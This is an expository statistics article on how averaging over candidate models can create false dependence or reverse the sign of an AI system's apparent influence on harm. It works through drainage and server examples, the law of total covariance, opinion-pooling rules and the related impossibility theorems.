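# False dependence and sign reversals when an AI system's influence on harm is measured on an average of models

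## Candidate models, their average, and measures of influence

An influence measure is a number meant to express how much one event matters for another. An evaluator of an AI system may want to know whether an action by the system, such as opening a valve or deleting a file, is associated with more damage, and how much more. Calculating this requires probabilities, and often nobody knows which ones are right. A common response is to write down several hypotheses about the world, give each one a probability, and compute everything from their weighted average. Statisticians have known for more than a century that such an average can contain an association that none of its parts contains, and that it can also reverse an association found in its parts.

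### Candidate models and the mixture

The simplest setting has two yes/no variables. The variable A records whether the AI system takes a certain action (a if it does, ¬a if it does not), and H records whether a certain harm occurs (h or ¬h). A candidate model M is a complete hypothesis about the world and how the AI system behaves in it. It gives a probability to each of the four combinations of action and harm. These four probabilities add up to one and form the model's joint distribution.

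The model weight w(M) is the probability that the evaluator gives to M before seeing the action in question. Earlier data may already have shaped it. *ELISA* (2026), which describes a toolkit for analysing X-ray and gamma-ray spectra, gives the usual Bayesian rule: a model's weight is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gave to the data. The mixture is then the single distribution

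P(a, h) = Σ w(M) · P(a, h | M),

where the sum runs over all candidate models, and the other three combinations follow the same formula. This is standard practice under the name Bayesian model averaging, and *CBMA* (2025), a paper on prediction methods, likewise describes the result as a mixture distribution over all models. The motive is sound. If the data do not single out a winner, choosing one model anyway can understate the uncertainty. But the weights remain sensitive to the priors, as *ELISA* warns, so two evaluators with the same models and the same data can end up with different mixtures.

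Suppose an AI system runs part of a city's drainage and opens a bypass valve whenever a pressure sensor trips. The harm is a flooded street. In both candidate models, a flood occurs on 30% of the days when the valve opens and on 10% of the other days. The sensor trips on 40% of days in Model 1 and on 10% of days in Model 2. The evaluator gives each model a weight of one half.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Mixture |
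|---|---|---|---|
| Valve opened, flood | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.075 |
| Valve opened, no flood | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.175 |
| Valve shut, flood | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.075 |
| Valve shut, no flood | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.675 |

A hypothesis about pipes and water might supply the 30% and the 10% in this table, but the 40% is how often the AI system acts, and without it there is no joint distribution to average. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for upper bounds on the probability of harm when the true theory of the world is unknown. In the interpretation they offer for an agent acting in a fully observed environment, a theory covers both the behaviour policy behind the observations and the transitions between states. They add in a footnote that a theory gives the consequences of an action in a state only if it assigns that action a non-zero probability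 there. P(h | a, M) is therefore undefined for a candidate model in which the AI system never opens the valve.

The same frequency of action cannot be used in every model when the AI system acts on information the evaluator lacks. The drainage system, for example, acts on a sensor reading that the evaluator does not have. How often the sensor trips depends on the state of the pipes, the weather and the quality of the sensor, all of which differ between the candidate models. The frequency of the action therefore differs between models too, even if the AI system follows one fixed rule.

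### Independence, covariance and difference in risk

Two events are independent when the probability of both together equals the product of their separate probabilities:

P(a, h) = P(a) · P(h).

Yule (1903), in *Notes on the Theory of Association of Attributes in Statistics*, preferred to state this as a comparison of percentages. If vaccination and smallpox were independent, the percentage of vaccinated people would be the same among those who caught the disease as in the general population. Yule also showed that if the equation holds for one of the four combinations of two yes/no attributes, it holds for the other three, so one check is enough. Independence within a candidate model is the same condition with every probability taken under that model: P(a, h | M) = P(a | M) · P(h | M).

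Covariance measures how far a pair of variables departs from this equality. If A and H take the value 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no",

Cov(A, H) = P(a, h) − P(a) · P(h).

A positive covariance means that action and harm occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two variables' standard deviations, so it has the same sign as the covariance and lies between −1 and 1.

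The difference in risk is easier to read:

P(h | a) − P(h | ¬a), where P(h | a) = P(a, h) / P(a).

For yes/no variables, the covariance equals the difference in risk multiplied by P(a) · P(¬a). The two measures therefore have the same sign or are both zero, as long as the action is neither certain nor impossible. In Model 1, the covariance is 0.12 − 0.40 × 0.18 = 0.048 and the difference in risk is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20.

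There are many other ways to measure influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) lists six measures of association for a table of two yes/no variables, including the difference in risk, the ratio of the risks and a measure of Yule's that amounts to the covariance above. Evaluators of AI systems also use mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, and attribution scores, which divide responsibility for an outcome among several inputs. All of these are influence measures in the loose sense that people compute them to say how much A matters for H.

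These measures may not capture influence, because P(h | a) is the probability of harm after someone has seen the action, and seeing an action can provide information that setting it from outside does not. Pearl's *The Sure-Thing Principle* (2016) distinguishes deliberate actions, which change the outcome, from passively observed events, which only predict it.

In the drainage example, the mixture has the same difference in risk as each model. From the last column of the table, P(h | a) is 0.075/0.25 = 0.30 and P(h | ¬a) is 0.075/0.75 = 0.10, so the difference is 0.20. It is preserved because the two models contain the same risks and differ only in how often the valve opens. If the risks differ too, the mixture can combine two associations between action and harm. The within-model association is the one inside a single candidate model. The between-model association arises when models with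 more frequent action also have more harm on average, or less, whatever the action itself does.

The between-model association resembles the work of a confounder, a variable C that affects both action and harm and so links them without either affecting the other. In the purest case A and H are independent for every value of C,

P(a, h | c) = P(a | c) · P(h | c),

and yet P(a, h) differs from P(a) · P(h). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of people who sleep in their clothes and wake with a headache. Sleeping in a shirt does not hurt anyone's head; among people who drank the same amount the night before, the association is gone. In the formula for the mixture, M stands exactly where alcohol stands in that example. Whether M is also a confounder in the ordinary causal sense depends on how the mixture came about.

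### Three origins of a mixture

A mixture may represent only a state of belief, where one candidate model is true, the evaluator does not know which, and the weights express that uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues describe a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows who. Averaging their predictions gives every member an equal vote, and the member who is right may well be outvoted. No real process follows a mixture of this kind. If Model 1 is true, the drainage valve opens on 40% of days, and if Model 2 is true, it opens on 10%. The mixture's 25% is wrong either way, though it may be reasonable to believe. Bengio and colleagues prove that the weights converge on the true theory as data accumulate, provided that the observations are independent and come from a fixed source, the true theory has some prior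 weight, and the set of theories is countable with no two identical.

An evaluator with a simulator can turn the same belief into data. The evaluator's program draws a candidate model at random according to the weights, simulates whether the AI system acts and whether harm follows, records both results, and repeats. Over many runs, the recorded frequencies approach the mixture's probabilities. The model varies from row to row only because the program draws one at random for each run. The program could easily have recorded which model it drew, so an analyst who works without that label has given up information that was available.

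An average of models can also arise from real logs. Suppose an operator runs several AI systems at different sites and collects their actions and accidents in one file without recording which system produced which entry. Each candidate model then describes one system at its site, and w(M) is that system's share of the entries rather than a degree of belief, so busier systems count for more. Because the systems actually exist and differ, the choice of system and site is a real confounder if it affects both how often the action occurs and how often harm does. No calculation on the columns for A and H alone can recover which system produced each entry.

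The arithmetic is the same for all three, so a surprising association can appear in any of them, but its meaning differs. In pooled logs, the association reflects a difference between real systems, which somebody could look for. In a state of belief, it reflects only the range of hypotheses that the evaluator has not been able to rule out.

### Mixed records and Simpson's paradox

Yule devoted part of the 1903 paper to the fallacies that come from mixing distinct records, and illustrated them with heredity. Suppose half of all fathers and sons have an attribute, but only a tenth of mothers and daughters do, and neither line inherits it. Then both members have it in 25% of father-son pairs and 1% of mother-daughter pairs. If the two records are mixed in equal parts, both members have it in 13% of all pairs, while 30% of parents have it. So 43% of the children of parents with the attribute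 have it too (13/30). For the children of parents without it, Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, gives 24% (17/70). A reader of the mixed record would wrongly infer strong inheritance. The association appears because parents with the attribute are mostly fathers, who are paired with sons, and sons have the attribute more often than daughters.

This is false dependence, where action and harm, or here parent and child, are independent in every part of the mixture but dependent in the mixture as a whole. Yule also warned that if doctors give a new antitoxin mostly to men, and women die of the disease more often, the antitoxin will seem to cure people even if it has no effect. An experiment can avoid this by treating the same proportion of each sex.

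*The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables* (Simpson, 1951) gives invented figures for 52 patients in which treatment goes with better survival among both men (8 of 13 treated men live, against 4 of 7 untreated) and women (12 of 27 against 2 of 5). When the sexes are combined, half of each group survives, 20 of 40 treated patients and 6 of 12 untreated. This is masking, in which an association has the same sign in every part but is absent from the whole. Simpson thought one could hardly reject the treatment as worthless when it benefits both men and women. But the paper also uses the same figures to describe a pack of 52 playing cards, some of which a baby had dirtied. Colour replaces survival, court and plain cards replace the two treatments, and dirty and clean cards replace the two sexes. Here the combined table gives the sensible answer, that colour has nothing to do with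 whether a card is a court card. The right interpretation therefore can't be determined from the figures alone.

Pearl reports that the mathematician Colin Blyth later coined the name "Simpson's paradox". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the name for any association that emerges, disappears or reverses when one divides a population into subpopulations. The most striking form is a full reversal, in which the association has one sign in every subpopulation and the opposite sign in the whole population. The encyclopedia traces the phenomenon to Karl Pearson in 1899 and to Yule.

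An example comes from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2020) compares the share of confirmed cases that ended in death in China, using figures from 17 February 2020, with the share in Italy, using figures from 9 March. With the ages below 60 grouped together, the paper's counts give the following results.

| Age | Fatality rate, Italy | Fatality rate, China | Share of cases, Italy | Share of cases, China |
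|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 40% | 69% |
| 60–69 | 2.5% | 3.6% | 18% | 19% |
| 70–79 | 6.4% | 8.0% | 22% | 9% |
| 80 and over | 13.2% | 14.8% | 19% | 3% |
| All ages | 4.4% | 2.3% | 100% | 100% |

Italy has the lower rate in each of these age bands, yet its overall rate is nearly twice China's because its confirmed cases were older, as the last two columns show. People aged 70 or over made up 41% of confirmed cases in Italy and 12% in China, and old people die of the disease far more often than young people. In the analogy to an AI system, the country corresponds to the action, death to the harm, and the age band to the candidate model.

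Which country did worse is still in dispute. Von Kügelgen and colleagues treat age as a mediator, a variable through which a cause exerts part of its effect, because the country influences who falls ill and age influences who dies. On that view, and if there are no hidden common causes, the overall difference is the total effect of the country. *Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle* (2024) finds the same reversal in similar data with just two age bands, 60–79 and 80 and over. It argues that China did worse if the figures reflect a hidden common cause with two possible values.

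The identity of the candidate model is never a mediator, because an AI system's action cannot influence which hypothesis about the world was true all along. Age, by contrast, can be a mediator, since the country may influence the ages of the people who fall ill. The remaining question is when an influence measure computed from a mixture describes what the action does within the candidate models, and when it comes only from not knowing which model applies.

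## How averaging makes an independent action look related to harm

When action and harm are independent in every candidate model, a short calculation gives the exact size of any false dependence in the mixture.

### The covariance formula

Write a_M for the action rate P(a | M) and h_M for the harm rate P(h | M). Independence within each model means that P(a, h | M) = a_M · h_M, so the mixture's probability of action and harm together is

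P(a, h) = Σ w(M) · a_M · h_M.

The mixture's own action rate and harm rate are the weighted averages ā = Σ w(M) · a_M and h̄ = Σ w(M) · h_M. The covariance is therefore the average of the products minus the product of the averages:

Cov(A, H) = Σ w(M) · a_M · h_M − ā · h̄ = Σ w(M) · (a_M − ā) · (h_M − h̄).

This is the covariance of the action rate and the harm rate across models. It measures the between-model association, which is the only association in the mixture here.

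With two models of weights w and 1 − w, the first action rate differs from the average by (1 − w)(a₁ − a₂) and the second by −w(a₁ − a₂). The harm rates follow the same pattern, and the sum simplifies to

Cov(A, H) = w(1 − w)(a₁ − a₂)(h₁ − h₂).

The product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, which means that the two models have the same action rate, that they have the same harm rate, or that the evaluator is certain which model is true. *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew's survey of ways to merge several people's probabilities, states the same three conditions as a theorem and credits it to work by Laddaga in 1977 and by Lehrer and Wagner in 1983. Elkin and Pettigrew call it extremely rare for an average to preserve independence. When candidate models are chosen to cover a range of possibilities, two of them will seldom have exactly the same rate.

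The covariance is never more than one quarter, because w(1 − w) is never more than one quarter, but that is enough for a perfect correlation. Suppose the AI system always acts and harm always occurs in one model, while in the other the system never acts and harm never occurs. Action and harm are independent within each model because neither varies. With equal weights, the mixture has a correlation of 1.

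The association can be large even when one model has a small weight. Suppose an evaluator gives 1% weight to an alarming model, in which the AI system acts on half of all days and harm occurs on 90% of days. The other 99% goes to a reassuring model, in which the system acts on one day in a thousand and harm occurs on 1% of days. The covariance is only about 0.004, but in the mixture the probability of harm is 75% on days with the action and 1.4% on other days. This happens because the action is so rare in the reassuring model that about 83% of its probability in the mixture comes from the alarming one.

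With three or more models, every pair contributes a term of the same form:

Cov(A, H) = Σ wᵢ · wⱼ · (aᵢ − aⱼ) · (hᵢ − hⱼ), summed over all pairs.

The covariance terms from different pairs of models can cancel. Take three equally weighted models with action rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and harm rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. Models 1 and 2 contribute a positive term, Models 2 and 3 contribute an equal negative one, and Models 1 and 3 contribute nothing because their harm rates match. The covariance is therefore zero, although both rates vary across the models. This cancellation depends on the weights. If new data raise the weight of Model 1 to 0.4 and lower the other two to 0.3 each, the covariance becomes 0.0027.

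### A simulation with 1,000 runs

Suppose an AI system maintains a company's servers. On some days it deletes temporary files, and the harm is a server outage on the same day. The evaluator has two hypotheses. In Model 1, the disks are small, so the AI system deletes files on 80% of days, and the power supply is good, so outages occur on 10%. In Model 2, the disks are large, so it deletes files on 20% of days, and the power supply is poor, so outages occur on 50%. Deletions don't affect the chance of an outage in either model.

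The evaluator simulates 1,000 days, 500 from each model. Leaving out random scatter, the results are as follows.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a deletion | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Outages in those runs | 40 (10%) | 50 (50%) | 90 (18%) |
| Runs without a deletion | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Outages in those runs | 10 (10%) | 200 (50%) | 210 (42%) |

In the pooled column, outages are less than half as common with a deletion as without one, because 400 of the 500 runs with a deletion come from Model 1, where outages are rare, and 400 of the 500 runs without one come from Model 2. An evaluator who saw only that column might wrongly conclude that deleting files protects the servers. The formula gives a covariance of 0.25 × 0.6 × (−0.4) = −0.06, and dividing by the standard deviations gives a correlation of about −0.26.

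If the outage rates were reversed, with 50% in Model 1 and 10% in Model 2, the pooled outage rate would be 42% with a deletion and 18% without, so the same harmless deletions would appear to make outages more likely.

Significance tests don't protect against this error. For the counts in the table, the usual chi-squared statistic is about 69, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, and more runs would push it higher. The association does exist in the mixture, and the test only assesses whether chance could have produced it, not whether deletions affect outages.

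### What a long log would show

In a long log from the company's own servers, the outage rate should be about the same on days with and without a deletion, rather than 18% and 42%. If Model 1 is true, 1,000 days of records will contain about 800 days with a deletion, 80 of them with an outage, and 200 days without a deletion, 20 of them with an outage. Both rates are 10%. If Model 2 is true, both rates are 50%. The evaluator can therefore be confident that a long log will show no association, while still assigning a correlation of −0.26 to deletion and outage on any single day.

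There is no contradiction, because the days in the mixture are not independent. Learning of an outage on Monday raises the probability of Model 2, and therefore of an outage on Tuesday. The days are only exchangeable, which means that reordering them does not change the probability of the sequence. Bruno de Finetti showed in the 1930s that an infinite exchangeable sequence of yes/no events behaves as if someone had first drawn a probability at random and then generated every event independently with that probability. The result extends to pairs such as deletion and outage. In the server example, the draw is the choice of model, which happens once for the whole log.

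The covariance is also −0.06 when the deletion and the outage are on different days. Within each model, what happens on Monday is independent of what happens on Tuesday, so the probability of a deletion on Monday and an outage on Tuesday is Σ w(M) · a_M · h_M, the same as for a single day. The covariance is still −0.06 for a deletion on Monday and an outage on the Sunday before, which the deletion cannot have prevented.

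If the evaluator's program drew one model and kept it for all 1,000 runs, the association would not appear in the simulation either. But in a log pooled from several AI systems, the association remains however long the log grows, because every system keeps adding entries.

A real log also changes the model weights. After a single day with a deletion and no outage, Model 1 is 7.2 times as likely as Model 2, and the covariance shrinks from −0.06 to about −0.026. After ten days with eight deletions and one outage, the odds favor Model 1 by about 160,000 to one, and the covariance is practically zero.

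A log can remove false dependence even if it contains little information about harm. Serious harms may be so rare that years of records barely distinguish one harm rate from another. But false dependence requires the action rates to differ between models, and frequent actions are easy to count. Once the evaluator has ruled out every model with the wrong action rate, the remaining models share one action rate, so the covariance is zero however much their harm rates differ. This doesn't help before deployment, when there is no log, and it can mislead if the log comes from tests in which the AI system acts more or less often than it will in use.

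### Other ways of combining the models

The false dependence may be specific to averaging, and another way of combining the models might preserve the independence of action and harm within each one. Statisticians and philosophers have studied this question as opinion pooling, which merges several experts' different probability distributions into one. If each candidate model is treated as an expert, the mixture is the linear pool, a weighted arithmetic average of the experts' probabilities.

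Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, explain why this rule is the standard one. They consider two requirements. The first is that the group's probability for each event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event. The second is that the group is certain of anything every expert is certain of. If the events include every combination that "and", "or" and "not" can form, and there are more than four of them, only a linear pool meets both requirements. They add that the first requirement conflicts with preserving independence that all the experts accept, unless the group always adopts the same expert's probabilities.

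The main alternative is the geometric pool. For each complete combination of outcomes, it raises each expert's probability to the power of that expert's weight and multiplies the results. It then rescales these products so that they add up to one across all combinations. In *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, Pennock and Wellman (2013) compare the two rules for two agents who agree that two events are independent. Agent 1 gives both events a probability of 0.5, while Agent 2 gives the first 0.8 and the second 0.6. With equal weights, the pools are as follows.

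| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both events | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.365 | 0.367 |
| First event only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.285 | 0.300 |
| Second event only | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.185 | 0.184 |
| Neither event | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.165 | 0.150 |

This table has 0.285 where the paper prints 0.41, because with 0.41 the four linear entries would add up to more than one. In the linear pool, the events have probabilities of 0.65 and 0.55. Their product is 0.3575, but the probability of both events together is 0.365. The two-model formula gives the same difference, 0.25 × (−0.3) × (−0.1) = 0.0075. In the geometric pool, the product equals the joint probability exactly.

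The geometric pool preserves independence because, when each agent treats the two events as independent, each agent's table is a product of one factor for the first event and one for the second. Raising these tables to powers and multiplying them together gives a table that still splits into two such factors. In the server example, the geometric pool gives an outage probability of 25% with or without a deletion.

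The independence may disappear when a third event is included. Pennock and Wellman point out that if all the agents agree that a third event depends on both of the others, the first two will generally become dependent in the geometric pool. Suppose the evaluator in the server example adds a third variable, whether a customer complains. Both models put the chance of a complaint at 50% in every case except a day with both a deletion and an outage, when it is 90% in Model 1 and 10% in Model 2. Geometric averaging gives less weight to combinations the models disagree about. When the evaluator pools all eight combinations and then ignores complaints, the pooled probability of an outage is 16.7% with a deletion and 25% without. Including complaints has produced a false dependence, even though they come after deletions and outages and affect neither.

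The geometric pool preserves independence that every agent agrees holds given all the other variables under consideration. For example, if there are only three events and every agent agrees that the third is independent of the second given the first, the same is true in the pool. But if two events are independent only when the third is ignored, the pool may make them dependent.

An evaluator has other reasons to hesitate over the geometric pool. If a single candidate model, however small its weight, makes harm impossible, the pooled probability of harm is zero. Elkin and Pettigrew also show that the result depends on how finely the possibilities are divided. In their example, two forecasters both put the chance of a dry day at 50%, but one thinks light rain is twice as likely as heavy rain and the other thinks the reverse. If the pool distinguishes light from heavy rain, the chance of a dry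 day rises slightly above 50%. A bet that costs 51 pence and pays £1 on a dry day would then look attractive to the group but unattractive to both of its members. Elkin and Pettigrew report that, among rules that produce a single distribution, only linear pools rule this out when everyone shares the same values.

The strongest reason for using the linear pool is what the model weights mean. A group of experts can choose among pooling rules because its weights may express respect or reliability. An evaluator whose weights are the probabilities that each model is true must use the linear pool, because those weights already fix the probability of harm at the weighted average of the models' probabilities.

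### The impossibility theorems

Christian Genest and Carl Wagner proved in 1987 that, within a class of pooling rules that extends beyond linear and geometric ones, only a dictatorship preserves every independence the experts agree on. In a dictatorship, the result always equals one expert's distribution. As Pennock and Wellman state the theorem, it covers rules that make the pooled probability of each state of the world proportional to some fixed function of the probabilities the experts give to that state. A state is one complete combination of outcomes, and the theorem applies whenever there are at least five possible states.

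The geometric pool could succeed with deletions and outages alone because two yes/no variables have only four states. Adding complaints raised the number of states to eight.

The theorem's condition may be too strong, because preserving every shared independence includes independence between contrived events, such as "the first and not the seventh" and "the fourth but not the second, or else the seventh". Pennock and Wellman therefore require a rule to preserve independence only between the basic events that the modeller named. A rule could meet this condition by ignoring the experts and giving every state the same probability, which always makes the basic events independent. To exclude such a rule, they add a unanimity condition, which says that if all the experts hold the same distribution, the pool must equal it. They then prove that no rule except a dictatorship meets all the conditions.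 The proof first shows that any candidate must be a weighted sum of the experts' probabilities plus a constant. Unanimity forces the constant to be zero, which leaves the linear pool, and the two-agent example has already shown that the linear pool fails to preserve independence.

### Whether preservation is worth demanding

Wagner later argued for a more modest aim than preserving every shared independence. *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation* (Wagner, 2011) finds that preserving them all is impossible, with a few exceptions, when the experts are peers with equal weight and the rule must work state by state for any distributions they might hold. Under looser conditions, a natural method preserves the independence of any fixed, finite list of variables. In an earlier version (2009), Wagner wrote of preserving "epistemically significant independence" for the particular distributions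 at hand. For an evaluator, the list of variables could contain just A and H. The simplest way to keep them independent is to average the action rates and the harm rates separately and multiply the results. In the server example, this gives an outage probability of 30% with or without a deletion.

Lehrer and Wagner suggested in 1983 that the new dependencies were fairly harmless, since people were unlikely to take much interest in them. Elkin and Pettigrew disagree, citing an argument by Henry Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli that a group whose pooling doesn't preserve independence will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Wheeler, in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, also uses loss aversion to defend preserving the experts' shared judgments that one thing is irrelevant to another.

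But the mixture is a consistent probability distribution, so an evaluator who uses it to price every bet cannot be guaranteed to lose. A guaranteed loss becomes possible when the evaluator combines the mixture with the models' shared judgment of independence. Suppose the evaluator prices a £1 bet on "deletion and outage" at 9 pence, as the mixture implies. Because every model treats deletions as irrelevant to outages, the evaluator also prices a £1 bet on an outage, cancelled if there is no deletion, at 30 pence. An opponent can buy the first bet from the evaluator and sell the evaluator the second, together with a bet that costs 15 pence and pays 30 pence if there is a deletion. The evaluator then loses 6 pence in every case, or £0.06, which matches the size of the covariance. The evaluator can avoid this loss by using the mixture for every bet, including the 18% for an outage after a deletion.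 The argument therefore works better as a warning against inconsistency than as a case against the mixture. The evaluator can use 18% and 42% as predictions but would be wrong to read them as the effects of deleting files.

Elkin and Pettigrew's own remedy is to keep the set of candidate models instead of insisting on a single distribution. The evaluator reports that the outage rate is 10% or 50% and that the covariance is zero in both cases. Without averaging, any independence that all the models share is preserved. If the evaluator adds all possible weighted averages to the set, as some theorists recommend, false dependence returns, and the covariance ranges from −0.06 to zero. The original set, however, has no place for weights, which is a considerable loss for an evaluator with good reasons to trust some models more than others. Without weights, one eccentric model can stretch the range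 of answers from almost zero to almost one.

### Combining causal judgments first

Richard Bradley, Dietrich and List explored a different order in *Aggregating Causal Judgments* (2014), in which a group first agrees on which variables influence which, then combines probabilities within that structure. In the server example, deletions don't influence outages in either model, so they don't in the agreed structure. The evaluator averages the deletion rates and the outage rates separately and again finds a 30% chance of an outage with or without a deletion.

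Averaging conditional probabilities one at a time can give different results depending on which event comes first. In another example from Pennock and Wellman, two agents hold different views about a pair of dependent events. If they average their probabilities for the first event, and then for the second given the first, the probability of both events is 0.30. If they start with the second event instead, it is 0.333. The linear pool gives 0.36. If the agents agree on which event causes the other, they can start with the cause, which at least removes the choice between 0.30 and 0.333.

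The drawback is that the combined distribution is no longer the evaluator's best prediction. Someone who sees a deletion has evidence for Model 1 and should expect an outage with probability 18%, but the 30% figure does not reflect that evidence. If the action does have an effect in the candidate models, agreement on the causal structure is also of limited help, because the association within models may have the opposite sign to the association between them.

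## How averaging reverses the sign of an association

If the action changes the risk of harm within the candidate models, the mixture contains both that effect and the between-model association. If the two have opposite signs, the result has the sign of whichever is larger in magnitude.

### The law of total covariance

If action and harm are dependent within a candidate model, P(a, h | M) is a_M · h_M plus the model's own covariance, Cov(A, H | M). Averaging this over the models and subtracting ā · h̄ gives

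Cov(A, H) = Σ w(M) · Cov(A, H | M) + Σ w(M) · (a_M − ā) · (h_M − h̄).

This is the law of total covariance. The first sum is the average within-model covariance. The second is the between-model covariance, which was the only term when action and harm were independent in every model. Teuscher (2021), in *The quantification of Simpson's paradox and other contributions to contingency table theory*, proves the same identity for three-variable tables without assuming which variables are causes and which are responses.

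Averaging reverses the sign of an association only if the between-model covariance has the opposite sign to the average within-model covariance and is larger in size. If the two have opposite signs but equal size, they cancel, which masks the association. If they have the same sign, the mixture keeps the right sign but may exaggerate the association.

### A harmful deletion that looks protective

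Suppose that in the server example, the AI system sometimes deletes a file that a running program needs. In Model 1, the system deletes files on 80% of days, and outages occur on 15% of days with a deletion and 5% of days without one. In Model 2, it deletes files on 20% of days, and the outage rates are 55% and 45%. A deletion therefore raises the risk of an outage by 10 percentage points in both models. The evaluator again gives each model a weight of one half and simulates 1,000 days. The results below leave out random variation.

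| | Model 1 | Model 2 | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a deletion | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Outages in those runs | 60 (15%) | 55 (55%) | 115 (23%) |
| Runs without a deletion | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Outages in those runs | 5 (5%) | 180 (45%) | 185 (37%) |

Whichever model is true, a long log from the real servers would show that outages are more common on days with a deletion. But in the pooled column, deletions appear to cut the outage rate from 37% to 23%.

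The law of total covariance explains the whole discrepancy. Each model has a covariance of 0.10 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.016, so the within-model average is also 0.016. Outages occur on 13% of all days in Model 1 and 47% in Model 2, so the between-model covariance is 0.25 × 0.6 × (−0.34) = −0.051. The total is −0.035, which matches the pooled column, where the risk difference of −0.14 gives a covariance of −0.14 × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.035.

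For two groups, Teuscher writes the between-model term differently, as the covariance of the action with group membership times the covariance of the harm with group membership, divided by w(1 − w). Here the covariance with being in Model 1 is 0.15 for deletions and −0.085 for outages, so the term is 0.15 × (−0.085) / 0.25 = −0.051, as before.

When the action adds the same amount to the risk in every model, the difference in risk is easier to follow than the covariance. The mixture's difference is then the true effect plus a gap in average background risk that the action does not cause. This gap is the average background risk when the models are weighted by their probability given the action, minus the average when they are weighted by their probability given its absence. In this example the gap is 18% − 42% = −24 points, the same as in the earlier version where deletions had no effect,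 so the mixture's difference is 10 − 24 = −14 points. The mixture would show harm from a deletion only if the deletion added more than 24 points to the risk in both models.

If Model 1 had the higher background risk instead, with outage rates of 55% and 45% against 15% and 5% for Model 2, the gap would be +24 points. The mixture would then show a difference of 34 points for an action that adds 10 in each model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls any case where the association in the whole is stronger or weaker than in every part an "amalgamation paradox", a name it takes from work by Good and Mittal in 1987.

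The within-model term is small when the AI system's behavior is nearly certain within each model. A model's covariance is its difference in risk times a_M · (1 − a_M), and this product shrinks towards zero as the action rate approaches 0 or 1. Suppose the system deletes files on 99% of days in Model 1 and 1% in Model 2, with the original risks. The within-model average falls from 0.016 to about 0.001, while the between-model term grows in magnitude to −0.074. In the mixture, the outage rate is now 15% with a deletion and 45% without. Reversals are therefore easier to produce when the AI system's behavior depends almost entirely on which model is true.

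### How seeing the action shifts the weights

The same reversal follows from Bayes' rule. The observed-action probability, P(h | a), is an average of the models' risks, but with new weights:

P(h | a) = Σ w(M | a) · P(h | a, M), where w(M | a) = w(M) · a_M / ā.

Deletions are four times as common in Model 1 as in Model 2, so seeing one moves the weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2. Seeing no deletion moves them to 0.2 and 0.8. The two sides of the comparison are therefore

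P(h | a) = 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.23,

P(h | ¬a) = 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.37.

If the weights stayed at one half, the average risk would be 35% with a deletion and 25% without, and the 10-point difference would reappear. In the mixture, a deletion is bad for the servers, but it also suggests that the power supply is sound and so that they were at less risk to begin with.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the men among Simpson's 52 patients recovered more often than the women whether or not they were treated, but 27 of the 40 treated patients were women and 7 of the 12 untreated patients were men. The larger share of women lowered the treated group's average recovery rate by just enough to hide the treatment's benefit.

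The sure-thing principle says that if an option is preferable whichever way an unknown fact turns out, it is preferable without knowing that fact. The principle is about choosing an action, whereas these probabilities come from observing one, so the reversal does not threaten the principle, although some writers have thought it does.

### Equal action rates rule out a reversal

Suppose the action rate is the same in every model, and is neither 0 nor 1. Then a_M = ā, so w(M | a) = w(M), and in the same way w(M | ¬a) = w(M). Seeing the action, or its absence, reveals nothing about which model is true. Both observed probabilities use the original weights, and subtracting one from the other gives

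P(h | a) − P(h | ¬a) = Σ w(M) · [P(h | a, M) − P(h | ¬a, M)].

The mixture's difference in risk is then a weighted average of the models' differences. If those are all positive, the average is positive too, so there is no reversal. The average also stays within the range of the models' differences, which rules out the exaggerated 34 points. For some other influence measures, such as the log-odds ratio, the size of the mixture's value can fall outside the models' range.

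*A Bayes view on Simpson's paradox* (Nehmiz, 2016) points out that random assignment of the action achieves this in large samples, because it gives every subgroup nearly the same action rate. In small samples, the rates will differ somewhat by chance.

If every model has the same overall harm rate, the between-model covariance is also zero and no reversal can occur. But this condition gives weaker protection because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the difference in risk may still be larger or smaller in the whole than in any part.

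The encyclopedia also gives a theorem, due to Lindley and Novick (1981) and Mittal (1991), about the direction of a reversal. For two candidate models, it implies that a harmful action can look protective only if the AI system acts more often in the model with less harm, and a protective action can look harmful only if it acts more often in the other model. An evaluator who knows roughly how the action rate varies with the level of harm across models can tell which mistake to worry about.

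### What the models' risks must look like

Different action rates are not enough for a reversal. The mixture's risk with the action always lies between the lowest and the highest of the models' risks with the action, and the same holds for the risks without it. Suppose the action raises the risk in every model. If even the lowest risk with the action is above the highest risk without it, the two ranges are completely separate and no choice of weights can reverse the order. A reversal therefore requires overlap:

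lowest P(h | a, M) < highest P(h | ¬a, M).

With two models, averaging can reverse the sign only if both of one model's risks are below both of the other's. *Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle* states the condition in this form. It means that the choice of model must affect the risk more than the action does. The server risks satisfy the condition, since 5% and 15% are both below 45% and 55%.

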